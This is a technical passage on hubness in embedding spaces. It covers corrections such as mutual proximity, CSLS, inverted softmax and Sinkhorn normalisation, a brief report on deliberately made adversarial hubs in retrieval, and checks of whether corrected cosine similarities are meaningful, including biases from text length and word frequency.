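In the earlier Gaussian cloud in 300 dimensions, the central point was typically 23.5 from the others and an ordinary point 24.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 in both cases. Suppose an ordinary point x is 22.5 from the central point and 22.7 from another ordinary point y. A random point has a 0.987 probability of being farther from x than the central point is, and a 0.977 probability of being farther from x than y is. The probability that a random point is farther away than x is again 0.977 when measured from y, but only 0.867 from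 the central point, because distances from the central point are generally shorter. Multiplying the two probabilities for each pair gives 0.86 for x and the central point and 0.95 for x and y, so y becomes x's nearer neighbour.

Two other methods performed very differently in tests. *Shared nearest neighbours* ignores the size of the distances and measures the overlap between two neighbour lists:

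SNN(x, y) = (number of items on both lists) / k

*DisSimLocal* subtracts from the squared distance how far each item lies from the centre of its own neighbourhood:

|x − y|² − |x − cₓ|² − |y − c_y|²

where cₓ is the mean of x's k nearest neighbours. A hub close to such a centre gets only a small reduction, so it loses its advantage over more remote items.

### Centring and scaling to unit length

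If the overall mean c replaces both local means, the DisSimLocal formula simplifies to −2(x − c) · (y − c), which gives the same ranking as the dot product of centred vectors. Also scaling those vectors to length one puts every item at the same distance from the origin, so no item is more central than another in that sense.

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, tested scaling to unit length on 10,000 points from a standard Gaussian, using Euclidean distance and k = 10. In 768 dimensions, it reduced the skewness of the k-occurrences from 11.62 to 0.37. When the Gaussian had a nonzero mean, scaling alone left the k-occurrences skewed, but centring before scaling removed the skew.

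Subtracting the overall mean is less certain to help with real embeddings, because they have unequal variances and often form clusters. Hubs in clustered data tend to lie near the cluster centres, so subtracting a single mean cannot remove all of them.

For real embeddings, Nielsen and Hansen used a stronger transformation, *f-norm*. It sorts the values in each coordinate and replaces them with the same number of sorted draws from a standard normal distribution, so each coordinate keeps its order but gets a mean near 0, a variance near 1 and a bell-shaped distribution. It then scales each vector to length one. Like standardisation, f-norm works on each coordinate separately, so it can leave in place a dominant direction that runs across many coordinates.

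### Evidence from nearest-neighbour classification

Feldbauer and Flexer compared twelve corrections on 50 data sets, including texts, gene measurements and images. They chose each method's settings to minimise hubness, then measured how well the k nearest neighbours predicted an item's class. DisSimLocal reduced hubness most, though not significantly more than mutual proximity, local scaling, NICDM or the shared-neighbour methods.

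The methods ranked differently on accuracy. Local scaling was the only method that significantly outperformed both Euclidean distance and cosine, while mutual proximity and NICDM outperformed only Euclidean distance. Shared-neighbour methods reduced hubness but did worse than cosine, and DisSimLocal considerably lowered accuracy on several data sets. Local scaling and mutual proximity caused no noticeable harm where hubness was already low. The earlier *Centering versus Scaling for Hubness Reduction* (Feldbauer and Flexer, 2016) also found that scaling consistently improved nearest-neighbour classification, whereas centring gave mixed results.

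Correcting for hubs can raise accuracy considerably when hubness is severe. In *Can Shared Nearest Neighbors Reduce Hubness in High-Dimensional Spaces?*, Flexer and Schnitzer tested three corrections on six data sets chosen for their strong hubs. On a set of Twitter texts, accuracy rose from 26.6% to 51.7% with local scaling and to 50.8% with mutual proximity. Both methods improved accuracy on all six sets, though by only about three points on one set of biological data. Shared nearest neighbours raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on the other three. Flexer and Schnitzer point out that this method discards the distances, which the other two use.

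Most of these comparisons predate modern text embeddings. Nielsen and Hansen tested four widely used sentence models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 19,000 posts on 20 topics. Besides skewness, they report the *Robin Hood score*, the share of neighbour-list places that would have to be reassigned to give every item the same k-occurrence. The table averages their results over the four models.

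| Correction | Classification error | Skewness | Robin Hood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 9.3 | 0.37 |
| f-norm | 31.2% | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| Mutual proximity | 28.9% | 14.1 | 0.29 |
| f-norm, then mutual proximity | 28.9% | 2.0 | 0.30 |

Nielsen and Hansen recommend combining F-norm with mutual proximity, but for these models mutual proximity alone achieves the whole reduction in error, even though it increases the skewness. F-norm removes most of the skewness but hardly changes the error.

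The probable explanation is that the collection contains 268 posts that are empty or consist only of spaces. In the model that Nielsen and Hansen examined closely, ten of these posts each appeared on more than 100 neighbour lists, while 252 appeared on none. If the 268 posts have identical embeddings, they are all at distance zero from one another, and whichever ten the program lists first will fill the neighbour lists of the rest. Mutual proximity cannot separate identical vectors, so these ten hubs remain and stand out more as it evens out the other counts. F-norm separates the posts because it replaces tied values with slightly different ones. Deleting the empty posts would probably have removed much of the skewness without any correction.

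On two larger collections, news stories and Yahoo questions, the four models had a skewness of only about 2, and the combined correction changed the error by at most 0.3 percentage points. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 sentence models. The combined correction reduced the error whenever the skewness was above 3, so they suggest 3 as a rule of thumb for when to correct. Because skewness depends on the size of the collection and a few duplicates can make it high, a value above 3 is better treated as a reason to inspect the hubs.

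### CSLS for two sets of vectors

In word translation, a learned map puts word vectors from two languages in the same space. The queries are vectors from one language and the targets are vectors from the other. A target that is close to most queries can become the translation of hundreds of unrelated words.

Dinu and colleagues addressed this by ranking the queries for each target by similarity, instead of the targets for each query. Their method then translates a query into the target for which that query ranks highest. A hub is similar to many queries, so most of them rank low on its list. Nielsen and Hansen cite a related study by Lazaridou, Dinu and Baroni in which reducing hubness improved both translation and image labelling.

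*Cross-domain similarity local scaling* (CSLS), which Lample, Conneau and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the similarities themselves instead of ranks:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the mean cosine between query x and its k nearest targets, and r(y) is the mean cosine between target y and its k nearest queries. The table gives an example with three queries, three targets and k = 2. Each cell lists the values for targets a, b and h, in that order.

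| Query | Cosine | CSLS | Best by cosine | Best by CSLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60, 0.30, 0.65 | 0.125, −0.485, −0.005 | h | a |
| x₂ | 0.30, 0.62, 0.66 | −0.49, 0.14, 0 | h | b |
| x₃ | 0.28, 0.25, 0.70 | −0.38, −0.45, 0.23 | h | h |

For x₁, the two nearest targets have cosines of 0.65 and 0.60, so r(x₁) is 0.625. The two queries nearest to h have cosines of 0.70 and 0.66, so r(h) is 0.68, but r(a) is only 0.45. The score for x₁ and h is therefore 1.30 − 0.625 − 0.68 = −0.005, and the score for x₁ and a is 1.20 − 0.625 − 0.45 = 0.125. Target h is still the best match for x₃, whose cosine with h is more than 0.4 higher than its cosine with either of the other two targets.

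Within one query's list, r(x) is the same for every target and doesn't affect the order, so targets can be ranked by cos(x, y) − r(y)/2. The r(x) term matters when comparing scores between queries, for example to keep only the most reliable translations.

### Inverted softmax and query banks

An ordinary softmax would divide each query's scores by their sum over the targets. *Inverted softmax*, which Smith and colleagues introduced in 2017, divides each target's scores by their sum over the queries:

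IS(xᵢ, yⱼ) = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(sₗⱼ/τ)

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine and τ is a temperature. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by τ does not change the ranking, and it turns the division into a subtraction:

sᵢⱼ − τ ln Σₗ exp(sₗⱼ/τ)

The method therefore subtracts from each target's similarity its own fixed number, as CSLS does. With a very small τ, that number is the target's highest similarity to any query. With a very large τ, it is the target's average similarity to the queries plus a constant, and subtracting it is equivalent to centring the queries. At intermediate temperatures, the number depends mostly on the queries closest to the target, much as CSLS uses the k nearest.

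A live search engine receives one query at a time, so it needs a *query bank*, a stored sample of typical queries, to compute these sums. As a safeguard, *querybank normalisation* (Bogolin and colleagues, 2022) applies inverted softmax only if a new query's top result is also a top result for at least one query in the bank. Otherwise, it leaves the similarities unchanged.

In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that results with the safeguard were nearly identical to those of plain inverted softmax. They report that more than 99% of the targets can fall into the active set, in which case the correction is almost always applied.

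### Sinkhorn balancing

Inverted softmax gives each target the same total weight but allows some queries far more influence than others. Suppose there are two targets and a bank of ten queries. One vague query has a cosine of 0.9 with both targets, and each of the other nine has a cosine of 0.5 with target A and 0.3 with target B. At a temperature of 0.02, the vague query dominates the normalising sum for both targets, so inverted softmax in effect subtracts about 0.9 from each target's cosines. Target A still leads target B by 0.2 on the other nine queries and remains a hub.

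*Sinkhorn normalisation*, which Pan and colleagues propose, balances both sides. It starts with the table of values exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) and looks for multipliers αᵢ and βⱼ such that, in the new table

πᵢⱼ = αᵢ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) βⱼ

each of the m query rows sums to 1/m and each of the n target columns sums to 1/n. The algorithm rescales the rows, then the columns, and repeats. Pan and colleagues use ten rounds. The system then ranks targets by sᵢⱼ + τ ln βⱼ. The query multipliers drop out of this ranking, but they affect the values of βⱼ. In the example, balancing cuts target A's lead with the nine queries from 0.2 to less than 0.005, so small differences between real queries would decide which target comes first.

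Pan and colleagues compared the methods on searches that use captions to find images and videos. The table gives recall at 1, the percentage of captions for which the correct item ranked first. The CLIP model embeds images and text in one space, and CLIP4Clip adapts it to video.

| Model and dataset | None | Inverted softmax, test queries | Sinkhorn, test queries | Inverted softmax, training queries | Sinkhorn, training queries |
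|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 58.8 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| CLIP, MS COCO | 30.5 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, Flickr30k | 74.2 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, MS COCO | 47.5 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| CLIP4Clip, MSR-VTT | 43.9 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 44.8 | 44.5 |
| CLIP4Clip, DiDeMo | 40.8 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

Sinkhorn normalisation with the test queries gives the highest recall in every row, with an average gain of seven points. Elsewhere the paper reports 48.1 instead of 46.4 for inverted softmax on MSR-VTT, so differences of a point or two depend on details of the set-up. Sinkhorn normalisation also reduces skewness more than inverted softmax does. On Flickr30k, for example, skewness falls from 2.24 to 0.50 with inverted softmax and to 0.07 with Sinkhorn normalisation.

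These gains depend on having all the test queries in advance, which is realistic for matching two fixed archives but not for a live search engine. Using the test queries as the bank also puts every image's correct captions in it. At a low temperature, the captions closest to an image dominate its sum, and these will often be its own. The correction then comes close to comparing each caption with the image's correct captions, which a separate bank would not contain.

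With a bank of training queries, Sinkhorn normalisation still adds about eight points for the original CLIP. In the other four rows, the change ranges from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 1.2, so most of the benefit in those rows depended on having the test queries.

### The size and match of the query bank

Pan and colleagues tried to improve the bank by adding training images or videos to the targets during balancing, a method they call dual-bank normalisation. The extra items give the training captions something relevant to match, so those captions put less of their weight on unrelated test items. Recall rose to 67.1 for CLIP on Flickr30k and to 41.3 for CLIP4Clip on DiDeMo. These scores are higher than those of either method with training captions alone, but lower than those of Sinkhorn normalisation with the test queries.

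Smaller banks generally gave lower recall and higher skewness. When the bank was smaller than the set of test queries, plain inverted softmax did better than the dual-bank method. A bank of captions from a different dataset gave much lower recall than one from the same dataset.

Even a bank from the same dataset can lower recall. For fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO, using the validation captions as the bank lowered recall from 47.5 to 46.9 with inverted softmax and to 44.8 with Sinkhorn normalisation. A search system should therefore build its bank from its own recent queries, test the correction on later queries that are not in the bank, and use the uncorrected cosine if recall does not improve.

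### When some targets deserve more use

Inverted softmax and Sinkhorn normalisation are designed to give every target an equal share of the total weight. This suits the standard benchmarks unusually well. The MS COCO test set has 5,000 images with exactly five captions each, so a perfect system would return every image equally often when the captions are used as queries.

Few real collections are like this. In the example with ten queries, target A might be a page on resetting a password, target B might be a page on changing a username, and the nine queries might all come from people who have forgotten their passwords. Sinkhorn normalisation would then remove nearly all of the correct page's advantage. It would do the same to the frequent tokens that are useful hubs in next-token prediction.

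If past use shows how popular each target should be, the algorithm can use those shares instead of 1/n as the column totals. For inverted softmax, the equivalent change is to add τ ln b to the score of a target with expected share b. At a temperature of 0.02, a page with ten times the expected share of another gets an extra 0.046. The shares should come from relevance judgements or from results that users found helpful, because raw counts of what the old system returned would restore its hubs.

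CSLS does not explicitly assume equal use, but it still penalises a target that is close to many queries, whatever the reason. A useful check for any of these methods is whether the items that lose the most places after correction were good answers.

### Cost

Once the query bank exists, inverted softmax and CSLS take little computation because they need only one stored adjustment per target. A system can use an ordinary dot-product index by adding a coordinate to every vector, set to the target's adjustment in each target vector and to 1 in each query vector. The index must not rescale the vectors to unit length afterwards. Adding a new target only requires computing its similarities to the queries in the bank. Sinkhorn normalisation takes more computation because adding a target changes the multipliers of all the others.

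Exact mutual proximity needs the distances between all pairs, about 500 billion for a million items. Estimating each item's distribution of distances from a sample reduces this number. *Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data* (Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues) describes methods whose computation grows only in proportion to the size of the collection. The Python package *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) combines hubness reduction with fast approximate search.

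A common shortcut is to retrieve a list of candidates by plain cosine and correct only their scores. This works if the right item is on the list. If hubs have pushed it from 20th to 150th place and the system keeps 100 candidates, rescaling their scores cannot recover it.

### Deliberately made hubs

Hubs arise naturally, but an attacker can also create one. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, added one manipulated image to the MS COCO collection. It became the top result for more than 21,000 of the 25,000 captions, while the largest natural hub was the top result for 102. The share of captions whose top result was correct fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. Such an image could carry advertising or false information, and the risk is greatest for collections that accept uploads from users.

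Querybank normalisation stopped these general hubs from ranking first and raised the share of correct top results to 49.7%. It was much less effective against hubs aimed at a particular concept. Those aimed at a group of related captions were the top result for all of their intended queries without the correction and for 95.3% with it. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the targeted queries differ too much from the typical queries in the bank.

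If a system recomputes the correction only occasionally, a new hub can also go uncorrected until the next update. A faster version that uses only part of the bank left general hubs among the first ten results for 45.2% of queries, compared with 12.2% for the full version. Counting top results separately for each topic might reveal some hubs that an overall count misses, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

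## Checking that a corrected similarity means something

Most of these corrections improve a geometric score, such as the average cosine, the effective dimension or the skewness of the neighbour counts. These scores don't depend on what the items mean, so shuffling the vectors among the texts would leave all three unchanged.

### Why a low average cosine proves little

The average cosine is especially easy to lower. In the earlier example of a fixed offset plus random noise, centring lowers the average from 0.8 to about 0, although the vectors represent nothing before or after. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that the average cosine of a set of unit vectors is lowest when they sum to zero, and centring moves almost any set towards that state.

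*Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) maps 120,323 papers from 34 transportation journals using SPECTER2, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. The median cosine similarity between pairs of papers was 0.833. Subtracting the mean, removing the first principal component and standardising each coordinate lowered it to −0.010. This procedure, which Choi calls whitening, is all-but-the-top followed by standardisation, so correlations between coordinates can remain.

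Centring alone probably caused nearly all of the fall. Choi credits most of it to removing the component, on the grounds that the component encodes the mean of the collection, but centring had already removed the mean, and the component held only 9.6% of the variance.

Choi also ran an independent test of whether similar authors later write papers together. Choi refitted the correction on papers published up to 2019 and combined the corrected vectors with subject tags and journal information. Choi then listed each author's 20 most similar colleagues and dropped anyone within two steps in the coauthor network. Of the 433,988 remaining predictions, 638 (0.147%) came true between 2020 and 2025. That rate is low, but it is 16.6 times the rate for partners drawn in proportion to their number of papers and 19.9 times the rate for partners who had published in the same journal. The most similar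 tenth of the pairs became coauthors 68 times as often as the least similar tenth.

These results are good evidence that the similarities contain information about future collaboration, but they don't show that the correction improved the similarities. In the only comparison Choi reports, raw SPECTER2 vectors did better than the corrected combination. Choi puts the difference at roughly one to two percentage points and treats it as a small loss. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the corrected combination's success rate was 0.147%, and a difference that large would make the raw vectors about 8 to 15 times as successful.

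Choi's explanation is that a high average cosine leaves the order of the closest neighbours intact. That is plausible, but it weakens Choi's claim that the topic map and topic communities would collapse without the correction. Both start from lists of nearest neighbours, so they should largely survive too.

### When training does not determine the cosines

Some cosines have a deeper problem because training never determined them. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves this for a type of recommender system. The data is a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, each with one row per item and k columns, so that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of XA are the user embeddings, the rows of B are the item embeddings, and the dot product of a user embedding and an item embedding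 is the predicted score.

One common training objective minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and λ sets the strength of the *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large values. Now take any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, and replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹. Then

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A D D⁻¹ Bᵀ = ABᵀ

All the predictions and both terms of the objective stay the same, but each item's i-th coordinate is now divided by dᵢ, which changes the cosines between items.

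Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0, and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predicted scores are 3 and 1. If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 3, the items become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3), and the user becomes (2, 3). The scores are still 3 and 1, but the cosine of the items is now 0.8. Swapping d₁ and d₂ would make it −0.8. If the model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

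A different regulariser removes this freedom by penalising the two sets of embeddings separately:

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Let p and q be the sums of squares in the i-th columns of XA and B. Rescaling by dᵢ changes their combined penalty from p + q to dᵢ²p + q/dᵢ², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. The objective therefore fixes the scale of each coordinate. The only change still allowed is to rotate XA and B together, which doesn't change any cosine.

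These cosines are unique, but that does not necessarily make them meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they give the best similarities. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, then compared by eye the cosines from three rescalings of the first model with those from the second. The patterns looked very different. They also cite evidence that the first model's regulariser often predicts new data better, so choosing between the two regularisers involves a trade-off.

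Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep models, but their proof covers only linear models trained on dot products. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* replies that the dimensions can't be rescaled arbitrarily if the model is trained on unit vectors, as contrastive models usually are. Scaling the vectors to unit length after training doesn't solve the problem, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions.

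The reply is right for most practical purposes, but its proof has a gap. If every item vector is (1, 1)/√2 or (1, −1)/√2, multiplying the squares of the two coordinates by 1.5 and 0.5 keeps both vectors at length one but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) adds the missing condition that the embeddings must be diverse enough to rule out such cases. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) similarly shows that when a model compares the outputs of two encoders by cosine, only rotations leave all the scores unchanged, provided the outputs are varied enough.

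The algebra of Steck and colleagues is therefore a poor argument against cosine similarities from models such as SimCSE or CLIP, but it remains relevant to vectors from models trained on dot products. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) notes that, for one family of word embeddings, any invertible matrix can replace D, so the embeddings are free to vary by more than rescaling.

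*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) extends the argument to hidden layers that feed into a linear map. Cain multiplied the hidden vectors of two small image classifiers by an invertible matrix and multiplied the next layer's weights by its inverse. The predictions stayed the same, but the lists of ten nearest neighbours changed. The old and new lists had a *Jaccard overlap* (the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.72, from which Cain reports that about 28% of the neighbours were different. But two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 items, so the figure is closer to 16%. As with the rows of an unembedding matrix, we can't tell from the predictions which set of cosines is right.

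### Frequent words look less alike than they are

Even a well-determined cosine can be biased. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) compared cosines between BERT embeddings with human judgements of words in context. They used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert labels for whether the word has the same meaning in both. They averaged each word's vectors over BERT's last four layers.

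A cosine threshold of 0.8 classified 66% of the pairs correctly. Among the most frequent tenth of the words, people judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, while the threshold classified only 25% that way. Frequent words still had lower cosines after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. A second dataset, with ratings from 1 to 10, showed the same effect for pairs of different words.

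The likely reason is that frequent words occur in more varied contexts, so their vectors are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere that contained each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Centring doesn't change these radii, so there is little reason to expect it to remove the bias.

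Adding word frequency to a linear model that predicts human ratings from cosine raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The bias can still matter in a study that compares common words with rare ones, because an average over all words can hide a large error in the most frequent tenth.

### Longer texts look more alike than they are

Text length can create a similar bias. Liu and Shu (2026) found this in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, which re-examined an earlier study by Liu. The earlier study measured whether comments on two political Reddit forums became more alike after the release of ChatGPT. It averaged the cosines between comments, using mean-pooled vectors from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT not trained for sentence similarity. Similarity among conservative users had been falling, and after December 2022 it rose 0.0081 above its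 earlier trend. Liberal users showed much less change.

To test the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. DeBERTa's average cosine rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase is eight times the reported break, although the comments and the people who wrote them were the same at every length. BGE, which was built for comparing texts, rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. A third encoder, mpnet, stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

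The conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then levelled off. The shrinking lowered the average cosine, and the levelling off looked like a break in the trend. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, from any group or month, 81% of the difference between the two political groups remained.

Length and content can change together, so this replacement test alone doesn't prove that length was the cause. In a more convincing second test, Liu and Shu cut one fixed pool of 8,000 long comments to match each month's observed lengths, so every month had the same mix of content. This reproduced 78% of the difference.

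Centring did not remove the effect of length on similarity. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean, DeBERTa's average cosine for the shortened comments was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments lie in separate regions away from the overall mean, so comments within each group still score as similar to one another.

### How centring can reverse a real difference

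Centring followed by scaling to unit length can do more harm than just failing to remove a bias. Liu and Shu showed this using a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from an AI system. Doshi and Hauser reported that stories written with AI help were more alike.

Liu and Shu re-encoded the 293 stories with the same three encoders. By raw cosine similarity, writers who had received one AI idea produced more similar stories than unaided writers under every encoder, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centring and rescaling, the difference changed sign, to −0.30 for DeBERTa, −0.23 for mpnet and −0.39 for BGE.

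A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are twice as many AI-assisted stories as unaided ones, and that typical pairs have the vectors

AI-assisted: (−1, 0.9, 10) and (−1, −0.9, 10)

unaided: (2, 1, 10) and (2, −1, 10)

The AI-assisted pair is closer together, at a distance of 1.8 compared with 2, and has the higher raw cosine, 0.984 compared with 0.981. If the rest of each group is similar, the overall mean is (0, 0, 10). Subtracting it gives the AI-assisted pair a cosine of 0.10 and the unaided pair a cosine of 0.60. The AI-assisted group lies nearer the mean, so subtraction leaves its vectors shorter, and the gap between them covers a wider angle.

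The real data fits this explanation. Two thirds of the stories used to compute the overall mean came from the conditions with AI help. Stories written with AI help lay closer to that mean, and their centred vectors were shorter by 0.31 to 0.61 standard deviations. In the small example, giving the two groups equal weight in the mean would restore the right order, with cosines of 0.47 and 0.38. This won't work for every collection.

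A safer measure is the squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories in its group. Subtracting a common vector doesn't change these distances, provided the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards. By this measure, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. For unit vectors, though, these distances give essentially the same information as the raw average cosine, so they need the same controls for length and dominant coordinates.

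### The checks, in order

The first check is to compare the corrected similarity with those of random pairs from the same collection, corrected in the same way. A corrected cosine of 0.12 has no fixed meaning, so the share of random pairs that score higher is needed to interpret it. If a fifth of them do, 0.12 is weak evidence that the two items are related.

The baseline should also match the items on anything that might affect the cosine, such as length for texts and frequency for words. When comparing groups or periods, the analyst gets this baseline by replacing each text with a random one of the same length from the whole collection and repeating the analysis, which requires no new embeddings.

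Cosine similarity clearly failed Liu and Shu's test on answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After ChatGPT appeared, the average DeBERTa cosine on the site Super User rose by 1.62 standard deviations, but random answers of matching length gave a rise of 1.90. Answers there had grown longer, from 103 to 109 words on average, so the cosines provide no evidence of a change in content.

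Next, the analyst estimates the mean and covariance on one part of the data and tests the correction on another. The split should match the intended use. Choi's cut-off at the end of 2019 suits a forecast, but SPECTER2 dates from 2023 and was trained on citations, some of which may have been made after the cut-off.

A quick way to do this check for whitening is to compare the variance of the whitened vectors in both parts. If you fit the whitening on 1,000 vectors of noise with equal variance in every direction, in 768 dimensions, those vectors will have an average variance of 1 per direction, but new vectors will have about 4.3. With 10,000 vectors, new ones will have about 1.08. A large gap means that the whitening has fitted chance patterns in the sample.

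The third check is to repeat the analysis with several encoders, including some trained for similarity. The table shows Liu and Shu's estimates of how much more similarity rose among conservative than liberal Reddit users after December 2022. The units are monthly standard deviations of each series.

| Measure | DeBERTa | mpnet | BGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 3.96 | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| Centred and rescaled | 8.87 | 1.59 | 3.28 |
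| Raw cosine within five length groups | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

The raw difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only for DeBERTa, so the original finding fails this check. None of the encoders shows a significant difference within length groups. But agreement between encoders is not enough to establish a result, since all three also gave the wrong sign for the centred stories.

The fourth and most important check is to compare the similarity scores with an external criterion that fits the question. Human ratings suit a claim about meaning, and labelled queries suit a search system. A claim about what a language model treats as similar needs a test of the model's behaviour, such as swapping two supposedly equivalent hidden vectors and measuring how much the predictions change. Deleting coordinates and recomputing the cosines cannot replace this behavioural test, because it tests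 only the similarity score.

Both the raw and the corrected vectors should be scored on the external test. A correction fails if it does no better than the raw vectors, as in Choi's comparison, however much it lowers the average cosine. Small gains also need a margin of error, because chance alone can shift a count of 638 successful predictions by about 25, or 4%. Important subgroups should be tested separately, since the threshold of Zhou and colleagues was right for 66% of all pairs but badly underrated similarity for the most frequent words. Published gains from whitening call for the same caution, because they varied with the model and the task.

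Analysts should report the raw and corrected results side by side, with the exact steps of the correction and the data used to fit it. If the two results have opposite signs, as they did for the stories, neither should be presented as the main finding until the analyst has found the cause. The analyst can start by comparing the average length of the centred vectors in each group. If one group's vectors are clearly shorter, scaling them to unit length may have created the disagreement, which the analyst can test by computing distances without that step.
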